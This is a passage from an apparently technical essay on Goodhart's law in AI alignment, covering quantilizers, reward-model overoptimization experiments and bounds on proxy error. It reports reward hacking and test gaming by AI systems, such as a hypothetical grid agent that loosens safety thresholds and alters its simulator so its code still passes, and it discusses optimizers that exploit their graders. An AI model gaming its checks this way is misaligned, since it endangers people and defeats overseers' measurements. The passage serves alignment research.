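The same thing could happen with the diamonds. If the AI holds a picture of diamonds up to a camera during training, and the developers mistake the picture for real diamonds and reward the AI, they strengthen its interest in pictures of diamonds. They might also reward the AI for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" when the rocks are diamonds. Later, with far more power, it might fill the universe with clear quartz. An AI that values transparent rocks is not fooling itself when it makes quartz, so its efforts to avoid fooling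 itself don't help the developers.

Turner responds to a similar objection with the example of a child who likes mocha and a parent who likes latte. The child is looking for mocha, not for differences from the parent. An AI that wants paperclips would find plans that are terrible for people, but Turner sees this as a conflict of aims rather than an optimizer exploiting errors in its measure. He is right about the AI's motives, but a universe of quartz is equally worthless to the developers whether the AI set out to cheat them or just preferred quartz. Shah argues that the AI's values direct its optimization, so any difference between those values and what the developers intended will have large effects.

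He also gives an example in which an AI's search puts pressure on its concept of a diamond, even though the AI doesn't intend to cheat. The AI runs a huge number of diamond factories and finds a process that saves energy but adds some impurities. At that scale, even a 0.001 per cent efficiency gain is worth a great deal, so the AI has a strong reason to consider whether the impure product still counts as a diamond. Every further saving could raise the question again. The AI has to work at keeping its concept accurate, much as a grader would have to defend itself against an evaluation-seeker.

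Turner's distinction still changes what developers have to get right. If an AI seeks high evaluations, the grader must be accurate about every plan the AI will ever think of, including plans it thinks of after it has become much more intelligent than the grader. If the AI seeks diamonds, the rewards must be accurate about the behaviour that actually occurs in training, which is much closer to average-case accuracy. The difficulty is then getting the value it learns to carry over to new situations, and a test on the training distribution can't show whether it will.

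Shah doubts that this makes Turner's design easier overall. An AI with good values could still damage them by making itself more intelligent, as people might if they could edit their own brains. A grader only needs to withstand the plans that this particular AI can find, not every conceivable plan. The grader could examine the AI's reasoning as well as the finished plan, and reject any plan that would make the AI more capable without improving the grader to match.

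### Pope's objection to the analogy with computer security

Quintin Pope criticizes the analogy between alignment and computer security. In the discussion of his 2023 essay *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reader wrote that security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back". Pope agreed, and said that the laws governing how training works are not thinking back. If developers created a misaligned AI, he said, it would be thinking back, and a security mindset would then be appropriate. But an AI that exists only in a possible future cannot interfere with the training that might prevent it.

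Pope illustrates the difference with a method that works 99 per cent of the time. If a security measure blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers study it, and soon it blocks almost none. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time, gradient descent will not adapt to defeat it the next time someone uses it. Pope regards such a method as very close to a full solution. He also points out that parents don't raise children with a security mindset, although child-rearing is the best-known example of shaping an intelligent being's values.

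Like Turner, Pope thinks a system can have good values without being robust to every input. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but that doesn't make people evil, and they try hard to avoid such situations. Pope offered some early evidence that AI systems might do the same. He gave GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, a hospital scenario in which it faced attempted manipulation. In about a fifth of its answers, the model said it couldn't control the cameras. In the rest, it chose to turn them off about half the time and nearly always said it would alert staff. The evidence is weak because Pope had adjusted the prompt and the model was only describing what it would do.

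The reader agreed that training is neutral but didn't think this settled the matter. Training searches for a network that scores well on an objective and data set, both of which the developers choose. If most choices lead to a misaligned AI, developers need something like a security mindset when choosing, even though nothing is opposing them yet. Another participant observed that the laws of training may not reason about what developers do, but the minds they produce do. Pope and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how often ordinary training produces a misaligned system, which can't be determined from the analogy with security.

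The absence of an adversary also does not show that nothing is searching for errors. Gao and colleagues saw training exploit a reward model even though they thought their models were too weak to manipulate it deliberately. Similarly, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by the research organization FAR AI in 2023, argues that when a main AI system relies on another learned system to evaluate it, the "adversary" that exploits the evaluator's weaknesses may be just gradient descent.

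This point partly supports both sides, because the absence of a hostile mind does not guarantee safety, but gradient descent is a much less resourceful attacker than a superintelligence. The FAR AI article calls it "relatively stupid". The danger also depends on what the attacker knows. It might have only a general idea of how the helper evaluates things, or be able to send the helper inputs and see the results, or have the helper's full code and weights. Keeping these details secret is not a reliable defence, because human researchers have often fooled networks they had no access to.

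Pope says developers can prevent many bad values simply by not rewarding bad actions, but he admits this is hard when the reward comes from a learned model whose exact behaviour its creators don't know. Errors in the reward model can therefore shape the AI's values during training, even if the finished system never searches for them.

### A very low failure rate without an adversary

Shah's own standard lies between ordinary testing and security. In his comments on Pace's essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, he agrees that any plan for building powerful AI needs some security-like thinking. Suppose developers rely on a detector that warns them when an AI in training starts to work against them. They need to be very confident in it, because a single miss could leave them with an adversary that is very hard to correct. But until the detector misses something, nothing is trying to get past it,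 so the first miss would happen by chance.

A safeguard against an adversary must not fail in any situation that the adversary could bring about. Shah's standard allows a safeguard to fail in many such situations, as long as the probability that any of them arises in normal operation is extremely small.

Simple arithmetic shows how small the chance of a system becoming an adversary would have to be. Suppose developers train a thousand AI systems, each with the same independent chance of becoming an adversary without anyone noticing. The last column gives the number of systems that developers would have to train and check, without finding any failures, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than the one in the first column.

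| Failure rate per system | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 systems | Failure-free systems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000,000 |

The top row is Pope's method that works 99 per cent of the time. Whether it is close to a full solution depends on how many systems people build and whether they can contain one that goes wrong. Real failures also wouldn't be independent, since systems trained in similar ways tend to share faults. The bottom row shows that testing alone can't establish a very low failure rate, because nobody will train three million advanced systems to check them. Developers would need some understanding of why failures are rare. Shah's standard is easier to meet than security against an adversary, but it still requires much more than good average performance.

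Shah gives several reasons to expect that adversaries will be rare. He thinks a system built to pursue one explicit goal would keep violating common sense and would stop being useful long before it reached human-level intelligence. A useful AI will have to learn the unwritten rules that people follow, and may also pick up their aversion to risk. It may also behave as if it is uncertain about its goals, and because extreme outcomes are good for only a few goals, an uncertain agent would tend to avoid them. Finally, some constraints are easy to learn. An AI doesn't need a perfect account of human values to work out that people don't want to die. Shah offers these reasons for optimism as expectations about how training tends to turn out, and gives no figure for the resulting failure rate.

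In the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a commenter pointed to Yudkowsky's stricter demand that a design stay safe however capable the system is. Shah agreed that this would be better, other things being equal, but he thought it would take much more time and effort, which developers may not have. He also hopes that AI systems will fail in visible and survivable ways before they can fail catastrophically.

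Shah said his whole argument assumes that AI capabilities grow continuously. If he became convinced they would jump suddenly, he would expect his beliefs to change radically and would be much less optimistic. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky does expect sudden jumps, but his case doesn't rest on them. He cares more about how capable AI systems become and how quickly, and progress could be continuous and still be too fast for people to correct their mistakes.

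## The view that limited capability and regularization keep pressure bounded

Even a system that searches for errors in its measure can find only those that its abilities and training allow it to find, and these may be small. This defence of learned measures doesn't depend on any assumption about the system's goals.

This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that real systems lack the knowledge or computing power to find the worst errors. The second is that designers can cap how far optimization moves a system from its reference policy. The first claim may stop being true when developers build the next system. The cap is part of the training procedure, so developers can keep it in place as systems become more capable.

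### Harm that takes skill

The argument for relying on limited capability starts with the fact that serious harm is usually hard to produce. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The robot needs training to do anything more, good or bad.

The same paper describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent is scored on the number of power outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. An agent that acted at random would struggle even to write a change that the engineers accepted. A very capable agent might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. It could loosen the thresholds to reduce shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the code still passes. Its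 score would rise, and so would the risk of a catastrophic blackout. But to plan this, the agent would have to understand the grid, the tests and the connection between them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also object to using the worst case as a benchmark. The worst possible outcome is what a knowledgeable agent would bring about if it tried to give people the opposite of what they want. Researchers who worry about misaligned AI mostly expect an agent that pursues some other goal and does damage as a by-product. Cutting down a rainforest is disastrous for its animals, but they would be worse off if people set out to torture them.

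Marklund and his co-authors propose a scale with two reference points. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is what they would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world arranged at random. Orthogonal value is usually far lower than baseline value, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. If baseline value is 100 and orthogonal value is 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might leave the world at 99.99, while an agent that leaves it at 10 has undone nine-tenths of the benefit.

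This describes an indifferent optimizer more fairly, but it offers little reassurance, because on this scale an agent can cause a catastrophe without malice and without coming near the worst possible outcome. A designer still needs to know how large an error the agent can reach.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed a cap on optimization that comes with a proof. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would choose the most profitable plan, even if it crashed the market. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions a reference policy might take. The reference policy could be a model of how human traders behave.

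The procedure has a single setting, a fraction q. Rank all the options by score. Starting from the top, keep options until together they make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability. Then choose among them in proportion to their original probabilities. Those probabilities add up to q, so the quantilizer has to divide each by q to make them add up to 1. An option that it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all the others drop to zero. (At the boundary it may keep only part of an option's probability.) So for every option x,

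Q(x) ≤ π_ref(x) / q,

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. Now let c(x) be any harm that option x might do, measured as a number that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all options gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_ref[c] / q.

Expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the reference policy.

The derivation uses no information about the score or where the harm lies, so the bound would hold even if an adversary who knew the whole procedure had designed the score. The bound is therefore a worst-case guarantee. It limits how much the optimizer can change and does not require an accurate measure.

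No other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a method made some option more than 1/q times as likely as before, the guarantee would fail whenever all the harm lay in that option. So no option can go above that cap, and the expected score is highest when the highest-scoring options get as much probability as the cap allows.

Best-of-n has a guarantee of the same form. It can choose an option x only if x is among the n candidates. Each draw produces x with probability π_ref(x), so the chance that x appears is at most n times π_ref(x). Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most n, and best-of-100 has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The table applies the bound to a harm that the reference policy causes once in a million decisions.

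| Quantilizer fraction q | Candidates in best-of-n | Harm multiplies by at most | Bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | none |

In the last row, the bound is 100 per cent, so it rules out nothing. Best-of-n can come close to these bounds when the harmful option has the highest score. With a million candidates, it would select such an option about 63 per cent of the time.

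A moderate cap on selection can help, as Gans's example with three outputs shows. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses C, the worst output but the highest-scoring one, 4 per cent of the time and A, the best output, 96 per cent of the time. The expected true value is 0.88, compared with 0.743 for no selection and 0.844 for the best result from best-of-n. At q = 0.1 the expected value falls to 0.80. Below about q = 0.064 the quantilizer does worse than no selection, and at q = 0.02 it always chooses C.

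Suppose a designer knows only that the measure's average error over the reference policy's behaviour is small, and must assume the errors lie wherever they would do the most damage. *Another view of quantilizers* shows that the safest choice is then to quantilize, or to do nothing if even quantilizing cannot guarantee a positive result. A low average can hide a huge error on a rare option, so putting all the probability on one such option would be reckless.

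### What the guarantee requires

The bound is a multiple of the reference policy's expected harm, so it is useful only if that harm is small. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the reference policy is a model of human behaviour. People may leave some failures out of the score they write, but they shouldn't often commit those failures themselves. Quantilizing is best when ordinary behaviour is fairly safe but some rare actions are disastrous. If even ordinary actions could do unlimited harm, only exact imitation would come with any guarantee, and if no action could do much harm, a designer might as well choose the highest-scoring one.

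The essay adds that doing somewhat better than a person must be enough for the task, and it leaves open whether this is true of any important tasks. Ordinary actions might also have large hidden harms that equally large hidden benefits usually cancel out. Selection could then multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits.

Long sequences of decisions weaken the bound much faster. Suppose a language model picks each word from the top half of its reference distribution. Any particular word becomes at most twice as likely, but a particular sentence of twenty words can become 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. If the harm comes from the sentence as a whole, a one-in-a-million sentence could become a near certainty. If each word does separate harm and these harms add up, the factor remains two. A designer can avoid the problem by treating the whole sentence as a single option, but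 nobody can sample thousands of complete sequences of choices for an AI that acts for months.

MIRI acknowledged that quantilization depends on the reference policy and has trouble with repeated decisions, and said that it was no "magic bullet". It also described an advantage over telling an AI to accept any good enough plan. Such an AI might decide that building a maximizer was good enough. A quantilizer would do this only rarely if the reference policy almost never does, because the 1/q limit applies to that action too.

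A simple penalty for unusual actions does not give the same protection. According to *When to use quantilization*, an agent that maximizes a mixture of its score and its resemblance to human behaviour tends to settle on one fixed action. If that action has a hidden flaw, the agent encounters the flaw every time, with no limit on the loss. The KL penalty used in training language models acts on the whole distribution of outputs, so its guarantees need separate analysis.

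### The overoptimization curves

A designer also has to decide how much pressure to allow. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows that a suitably constrained agent can do some good even with a crude measure, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. The constraint is a KL penalty for leaving a safe starting distribution, and the optimization pressure, λ, is the weight on the score relative to that penalty. The theorem holds as long as some of the starting policies are better than others.

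When λ is close to zero, expected true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value under the starting distribution, so any measure that correlates positively with the goal is useful if the pressure is low enough. The theorem proves only that a suitable λ exists, so developers have to find it by experiment.

Gao and colleagues carried out the best-known experiment of this kind in 2022. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimized language models against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could measure the true objective throughout, which would have been very expensive with human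 judges.

They measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL, and found that two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimization improves the true score, and β how quickly errors reduce that gain. Their values differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. In the reinforcement learning formula, the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

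For best-of-n, that can mean far more candidates, because the KL is only log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at a KL of 4, with about 150 candidates, and returns to its starting value only at about 24 million candidates.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000. β fell smoothly and predictably as reward model size increased. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the proxy more. Its true score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly the same.

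These results are the best evidence for the view that pressure stays bounded. The decline was gradual, developers could predict roughly where it would begin, and it did not begin sooner with a more capable policy. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, which suggests that distance from the starting point mattered more than how developers limited that distance.

But the researchers compared only two sizes of policy. They also warned that KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods, since a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour while adding little KL. An anticipating optimizer would be good at finding such changes. Their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, which they thought might appear abruptly and break the trends. Because it relied on a gold model, the experiment also could not detect cases where human judges themselves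 approve of the wrong answer.

### What later experiments did to the curves

Gao and his co-authors had no clean formula for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the answers as having independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between answers and a KL budget of K, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the expected gain in true value is at most

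σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term limits how much any policy can gain within its KL budget. The second comes from the data. If an answer appears in no comparison, the data can't distinguish it, so its expected value is the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), no information guides further optimization. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the largest possible gain is about 5.2 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and only 5.6 with three million.

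The safe KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. The KL of best-of-n also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so ten times as many comparisons would justify considering roughly ten times as many candidates, but would increase the maximum gain by only about 8 per cent.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57 per cent. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the data are stronger evidence of slow growth than of its exact form.

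The theory bounds how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't explain why the true score falls after the peak. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model, which could not learn about the grader, so the results provide no evidence about optimizers that anticipate their measure.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. The graders were language models that judged which of two stories was better, and a larger model with 32 billion parameters served as the gold judge. In one run, the policy's gold Elo rating, which measures strength from the results of pairwise contests, rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. Evidently, the true score can still rise and then fall with newer models and a different training method. How soon and how far it falls depends heavily on the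 kind of grader, so a curve from one system is harder to apply to another.

### How long a limit on ability lasts

If a system is too weak to find a measure's worst error, a stronger one may still find it later, even if the measure hasn't changed. The policies in the 2022 experiments were versions of GPT-3, and later language models are far more capable.

The protection from limited capability can also end suddenly. A blind sampler that could draw only a thousand samples is still unlikely to find a one-in-a-billion error with ten times as much computing power, but an optimizer that anticipates its measure may find the error in a few attempts. Developers who watched the cost of blind search fall would see no sign that optimizers were about to gain this ability. The smooth curves come from systems that could not anticipate their measure, so developers cannot use them to predict when anticipation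 will begin.

A cap on movement from the reference policy doesn't expire in this way, because the quantilizer's bound holds however capable the optimizer is. But stronger models also change the reference policy. If the reference policy is a capable language model that sometimes infers how its grader behaves, outputs that exploit the grader may no longer be rare. Suppose their rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. With best-of-100, the upper bound on the probability of choosing one rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The cap still allows at most a hundredfold increase, but the starting rate is higher. A designer can respond by using an older or more cautious reference policy, but this makes the system less useful.

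*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats early stopping and a penalty for leaving the base policy as two ways to limit what an agent learns about its environment. Both also limit how much good it can do. A system that must stay close to what people already do is unlikely to find a cure that nobody has thought of. Developers want very capable AI in large part because they hope for such discoveries, so they have a reason to loosen limits on capability.

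### Graders that improve too

Defenders reply that developers can improve the measure too, by using each generation of models to build a better grader. A stronger optimizer then need not face the same errors. The 2022 experiments give this some support, since larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the decline.

Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh judgements as the policy changes. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true score is

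R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining the reward model over k stages adds βd log k to the gain at distance d. At the distance where a single reward model gives its best result, its gain is βd, so ten stages would give about 3.3 times as much. This is a projection from the fitted curve, and they expected it to fail once the stages became too short. Retraining also requires the people or models supplying the fresh judgements to recognize exploits.

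The stories experiment partly supports this view. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against graders of several sizes. Among graders that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning, larger ones produced better policies, even when the grader was already bigger than the policy. Whether graders can keep up with policies that actively look for grading errors is a separate empirical question.

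A grader's accuracy was a less reliable guide to the quality of the policy it would produce. At every size tested, graders that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than graders that simply answered. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the reasoning graders produced a lower peak rating. The two kinds of grader had also been trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Some partly trained reasoning graders produced better policies than their later, more accurate versions.

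## How much a known average error allows an optimizer to lose

A developer who has tested a measure on ordinary inputs knows roughly how large its errors are on those inputs. People disagree about how useful that knowledge is once something optimizes the measure, and mathematics can settle part of the disagreement. A known average error limits the loss tightly when optimization is mild, but under strong optimization the limit is too loose to rule out much. The actual loss within that limit depends on how often extreme errors occur and which options have them.

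### Independent error

If the error is independent of true value, an excellent option is no more likely to be overrated than a terrible one. Selecting for a high score then can't do worse, on average, than picking at random from the reference policy. This is because, for any given error, an option reaches a score of t only if its true value is at least t minus that error, and setting a minimum for true value can't lower its average.

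How much selection helps depends on the tail of the error. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The normal distribution has a light tail, and fewer than 1 per cent of the draws that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. If the chance of exceeding x is instead proportional to 1/x³, about half of the draws that exceed 4 also exceed 5, and 97 per cent of those that exceed 100 also exceed 101.

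Suppose half the candidates are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth 0, and a selector accepts only those that score at least t. A good candidate passes if its error e is at least t − 1, and a bad one passes if e is at least t. The ratio of good to bad accepted candidates is therefore P(e ≥ t − 1) / P(e ≥ t). The table gives the share of accepted candidates that are good for three kinds of error, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

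| Score required | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error (1/x³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 99.997% | 88% | 77% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 88% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 88% | 51% |

(The exponential and power-law errors are always positive here. Subtracting their averages would shift the scores but change no ranking.)

With normal error, the one-point advantage of a good candidate matters more at higher scores, because an error of t becomes increasingly rare relative to an error of t − 1. With exponential error, the advantage stays the same. With power-law error, it fades, because an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99. The share of good candidates in the power-law column peaks at about 95 per cent, at a required score of 1.6, then falls towards the 50 per cent that random choice would give.

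El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, named these patterns weak Goodhart, where pushing the score higher is useless, and strong Goodhart, where it is harmful. They proved that, when true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponential error gives a plateau and power-law error gives a rise, then a fall to the starting level. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses "benign" for cases where optimization remains useful.

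The labels can mislead because El-Mhamdi and Hoang define them by the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. When both true value and error are normal, that correlation slowly shrinks to zero as the score cutoff rises, so they count the case as a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But the expected true value of the top scorers keeps rising.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general theorems. It assumes that true value has a finite average and that the designer accepts only options scoring above t. If true value has no upper limit and the error's tail shrinks fast enough that P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) tends to zero, then the expected true value of accepted options grows without limit as t rises. But if the error has a heavy tail that meets a technical condition, as most familiar heavy-tailed distributions do, and the tail of true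 value is lighter by more than a factor of t, the expected true value falls back to the reference policy's average. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the designer ends up no worse off than without any optimization.

Even when errors are independent of true value, a measure degrades gracefully under blind optimization only under certain conditions, and a high correlation between score and true value does not ensure that they are met. For power-law error and a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counterproductive once a designer keeps a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 that fraction is nearly half. Keeping only the top 1 per cent without that risk would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. In one of their examples where true value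 also follows a power law, the harm begins only when the designer keeps about one option in four million.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and his co-authors tried to find out which kind of tail reward models have. They used Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model with seven billion parameters, to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal. They also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with Starling and a smaller reward model. The smaller model's scores again looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences raised Starling's score only from an average of about 0.3 to 2.2, but it covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

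These results are some evidence for light tails, but they concern the score, not the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, because otherwise heavy tails in error and true value would have to cancel out, which they consider unusual. However, a capped score makes this cancellation likely if very bad outcomes are possible, because capping the score does not cap the error. Suppose a judge gives marks from 1 to 10, and a plan that earns a 10 would do so much damage that its true value is −1,000 on the same scale. The error is 1,010, although the mark is ordinary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the general point that if the measure has no long tail, the upper tail of the error mirrors the lower tail of true value.

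*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers can't know the error's tail because they can't write down the true objective, and that strong Goodhart is therefore a plausible default. It acknowledges that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Developers who don't know the tail have good reason not to rely on the benign case, but not knowing it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy.

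Light-tailed error that is independent of true value could not have produced the fall in true score that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments most likely depended on true value, though they allow that the reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

### Error that depends on true value

In the judge's marks example, only a terrible plan can have an error of 1,010. When error depends on a plan's quality in this way, selection is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as random choice.

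Dependence between error and true value is sometimes harmless. If the two are jointly normal, a measure that correlates positively with true value stays useful at any optimization pressure. Otherwise, the correlation on ordinary options can be a poor guide to how useful the measure is under strong pressure.

A footnote by Kwa and colleagues shows how easily the good results can fail. In its example, true value is normal with standard deviation 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other options have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, and the measure is exact for the best options. Yet at very high scores almost every accepted option comes from the middle band, because a large error there is much more common than a large true value. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected true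 value as 0. The limit is actually 1, because accepted options from the band cluster near its top, but they are right that true value stops growing. If every option had the middle band's error distribution, regardless of true value, expected true value would grow by about a fifth of a point for each extra point of score, so removing error from the best options makes strong selection less useful.

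El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is slightly heavier where true value is lower. As the required score rises, expected true value falls without limit. A developer could measure the error's average and variance separately for good, mediocre and terrible options, find no difference, and still cause unbounded harm by optimizing the measure.

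They also simulated a simple recommender system in which a user has a fixed taste, but the content they have already seen shifts what they ask for next. The measure was correct except that it underestimated how easily content sways the user. The measure and the true objective had a correlation of 0.8 over the range of designs considered. Of 100,000 randomly drawn designs, the one with the highest measured score (61,099) had a true score of 986, while the best design had a true score of 56,539. Picking the top scorer from a random sample was enough to cause this loss, even though nothing in the simulation had a model of the measure.

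Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, report a similar failure in a traffic simulator, where a few automated cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The true objective was short commutes, and the measure was average speed, which goes with short commutes when people drive normally. After reinforcement learning, the automated cars raised average speed by blocking the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone trying to join it waited. The true score fell from −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380. In all five environments that they tested, including a language model trained on a reward model, the measure correlated with the true objective under ordinary behaviour, and unrestrained optimization lowered the true score.

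### A bound that needs only the spread of the error

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) proves a bound that assumes nothing about tails or independence. The bound uses a measure of how far the optimizer has moved and the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy, σ_e, which the paper calls the error's spread.

For each option x, let w(x) = π(x) / π_ref(x) be the factor by which the optimizer multiplies its probability. An option that becomes ten times as likely has w = 10, and an option that the optimizer drops has w = 0. Under the reference policy these weights average 1. The chi-squared divergence is their average squared distance from 1:

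χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²].

It is zero if the optimizer changes nothing. Because of the square, one very large increase counts for more than many small ones.

Call the rise in average score over the reference policy the measured gain, and the rise in average true value the true gain. If the optimizer uses only options that the reference policy could produce, then

|measured gain − true gain| ≤ σ_e · √χ².

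The proof is short:

1. Since M = G + e, the difference between the two gains is the rise in average error, E_π[e] − E_ref[e].
2. Averaging over the new policy is the same as averaging over the reference policy with weights w, so the difference equals E_ref[(w − 1)e].
3. The quantity w − 1 averages zero, so subtracting the average error ē changes nothing. The difference is E_ref[(w − 1)(e − ē)].
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is no larger than the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. Here those are √χ² and σ_e.

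The inequality becomes an equality when the two quantities are proportional, so the worst possible error overrates each option in proportion to its added weight, w − 1. Since such an error can exist for any choice of weights, no smaller bound holds for every error with the same spread.

The bound holds in Gans's example with three outputs. When the policy produces only C, which has a reference probability of 0.02, the weight on C is 50 and √χ² is exactly 7. The spread of the error is about 0.10, so the gap between the measured and true gains can be at most 0.70. The measured gain is 0.09 and the true gain is −0.34, a gap of 0.43.

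The bound is informative when the optimizer changes the distribution over options only a little. If it keeps the better-scoring half of the options, every weight is either 2 or 0, √χ² is 1, and the true gain can fall short of the measured gain by at most σ_e. √χ² is √(N/k − 1) when the optimizer keeps the best k of N equally likely candidates, and √(1/q − 1) for a quantilizer with fraction q.

Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result in terms of correlation. If score and true value have correlation r under the reference policy, and standard deviations σ_M and σ_G, then

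true gain / σ_G ≥ (1/r) · [measured gain / σ_M − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

When the error is uncorrelated with true value, this gives the same guarantee as the bound of Bakshi and Bose.

A better way of choosing among the options cannot remove the problem. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show this for any method that samples answers from a language model and scores them with an imperfect reward model, however much computing power it uses. Let ε² be the average squared error under the reference policy, and let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of a better policy that the designer wants to match. For any such method, and any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a true objective and a reward model with that average error for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). This shortfall measures gains that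 the designer misses rather than losses relative to the reference policy, but it grows with the same square root.

### Choosing the best of 256

A numerical example illustrates the difference between a typical error and the worst possible one. Suppose an optimizer picks the top scorer from 256 candidates. Their true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and spread 1, and the error in their scores has spread 0.5.

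The first case is independent normal error. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. The largest of 256 normal draws is on average 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.2. Error accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores (0.25 out of 1.25), so on average it makes up a fifth of the winner's score, about 0.6, and the remaining 2.5 is true value. A perfect measure would have found a candidate worth about 2.8, so the designer loses only about 0.3.

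This case keeps the same candidates and spread of error but drops the assumption of independence. Putting all the weight on one candidate gives √χ² = √255, or about 16, so the bound on the gap is 0.5 × 16, or about 8.

An error reaches this bound if it is +7.98 for one candidate and −0.0313 for each of the other 255. The average error is zero, and the average square is (7.98² + 255 × 0.0313²) / 256 = 0.25, so the spread is 0.5. If the overrated candidate is the worst of the batch, with a true value of about −2.8, it scores about 5.2. The next-best score is about 2.8, so the optimizer picks the worst candidate.

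| | Independent normal error | Error concentrated on one candidate |
|---|---|---|
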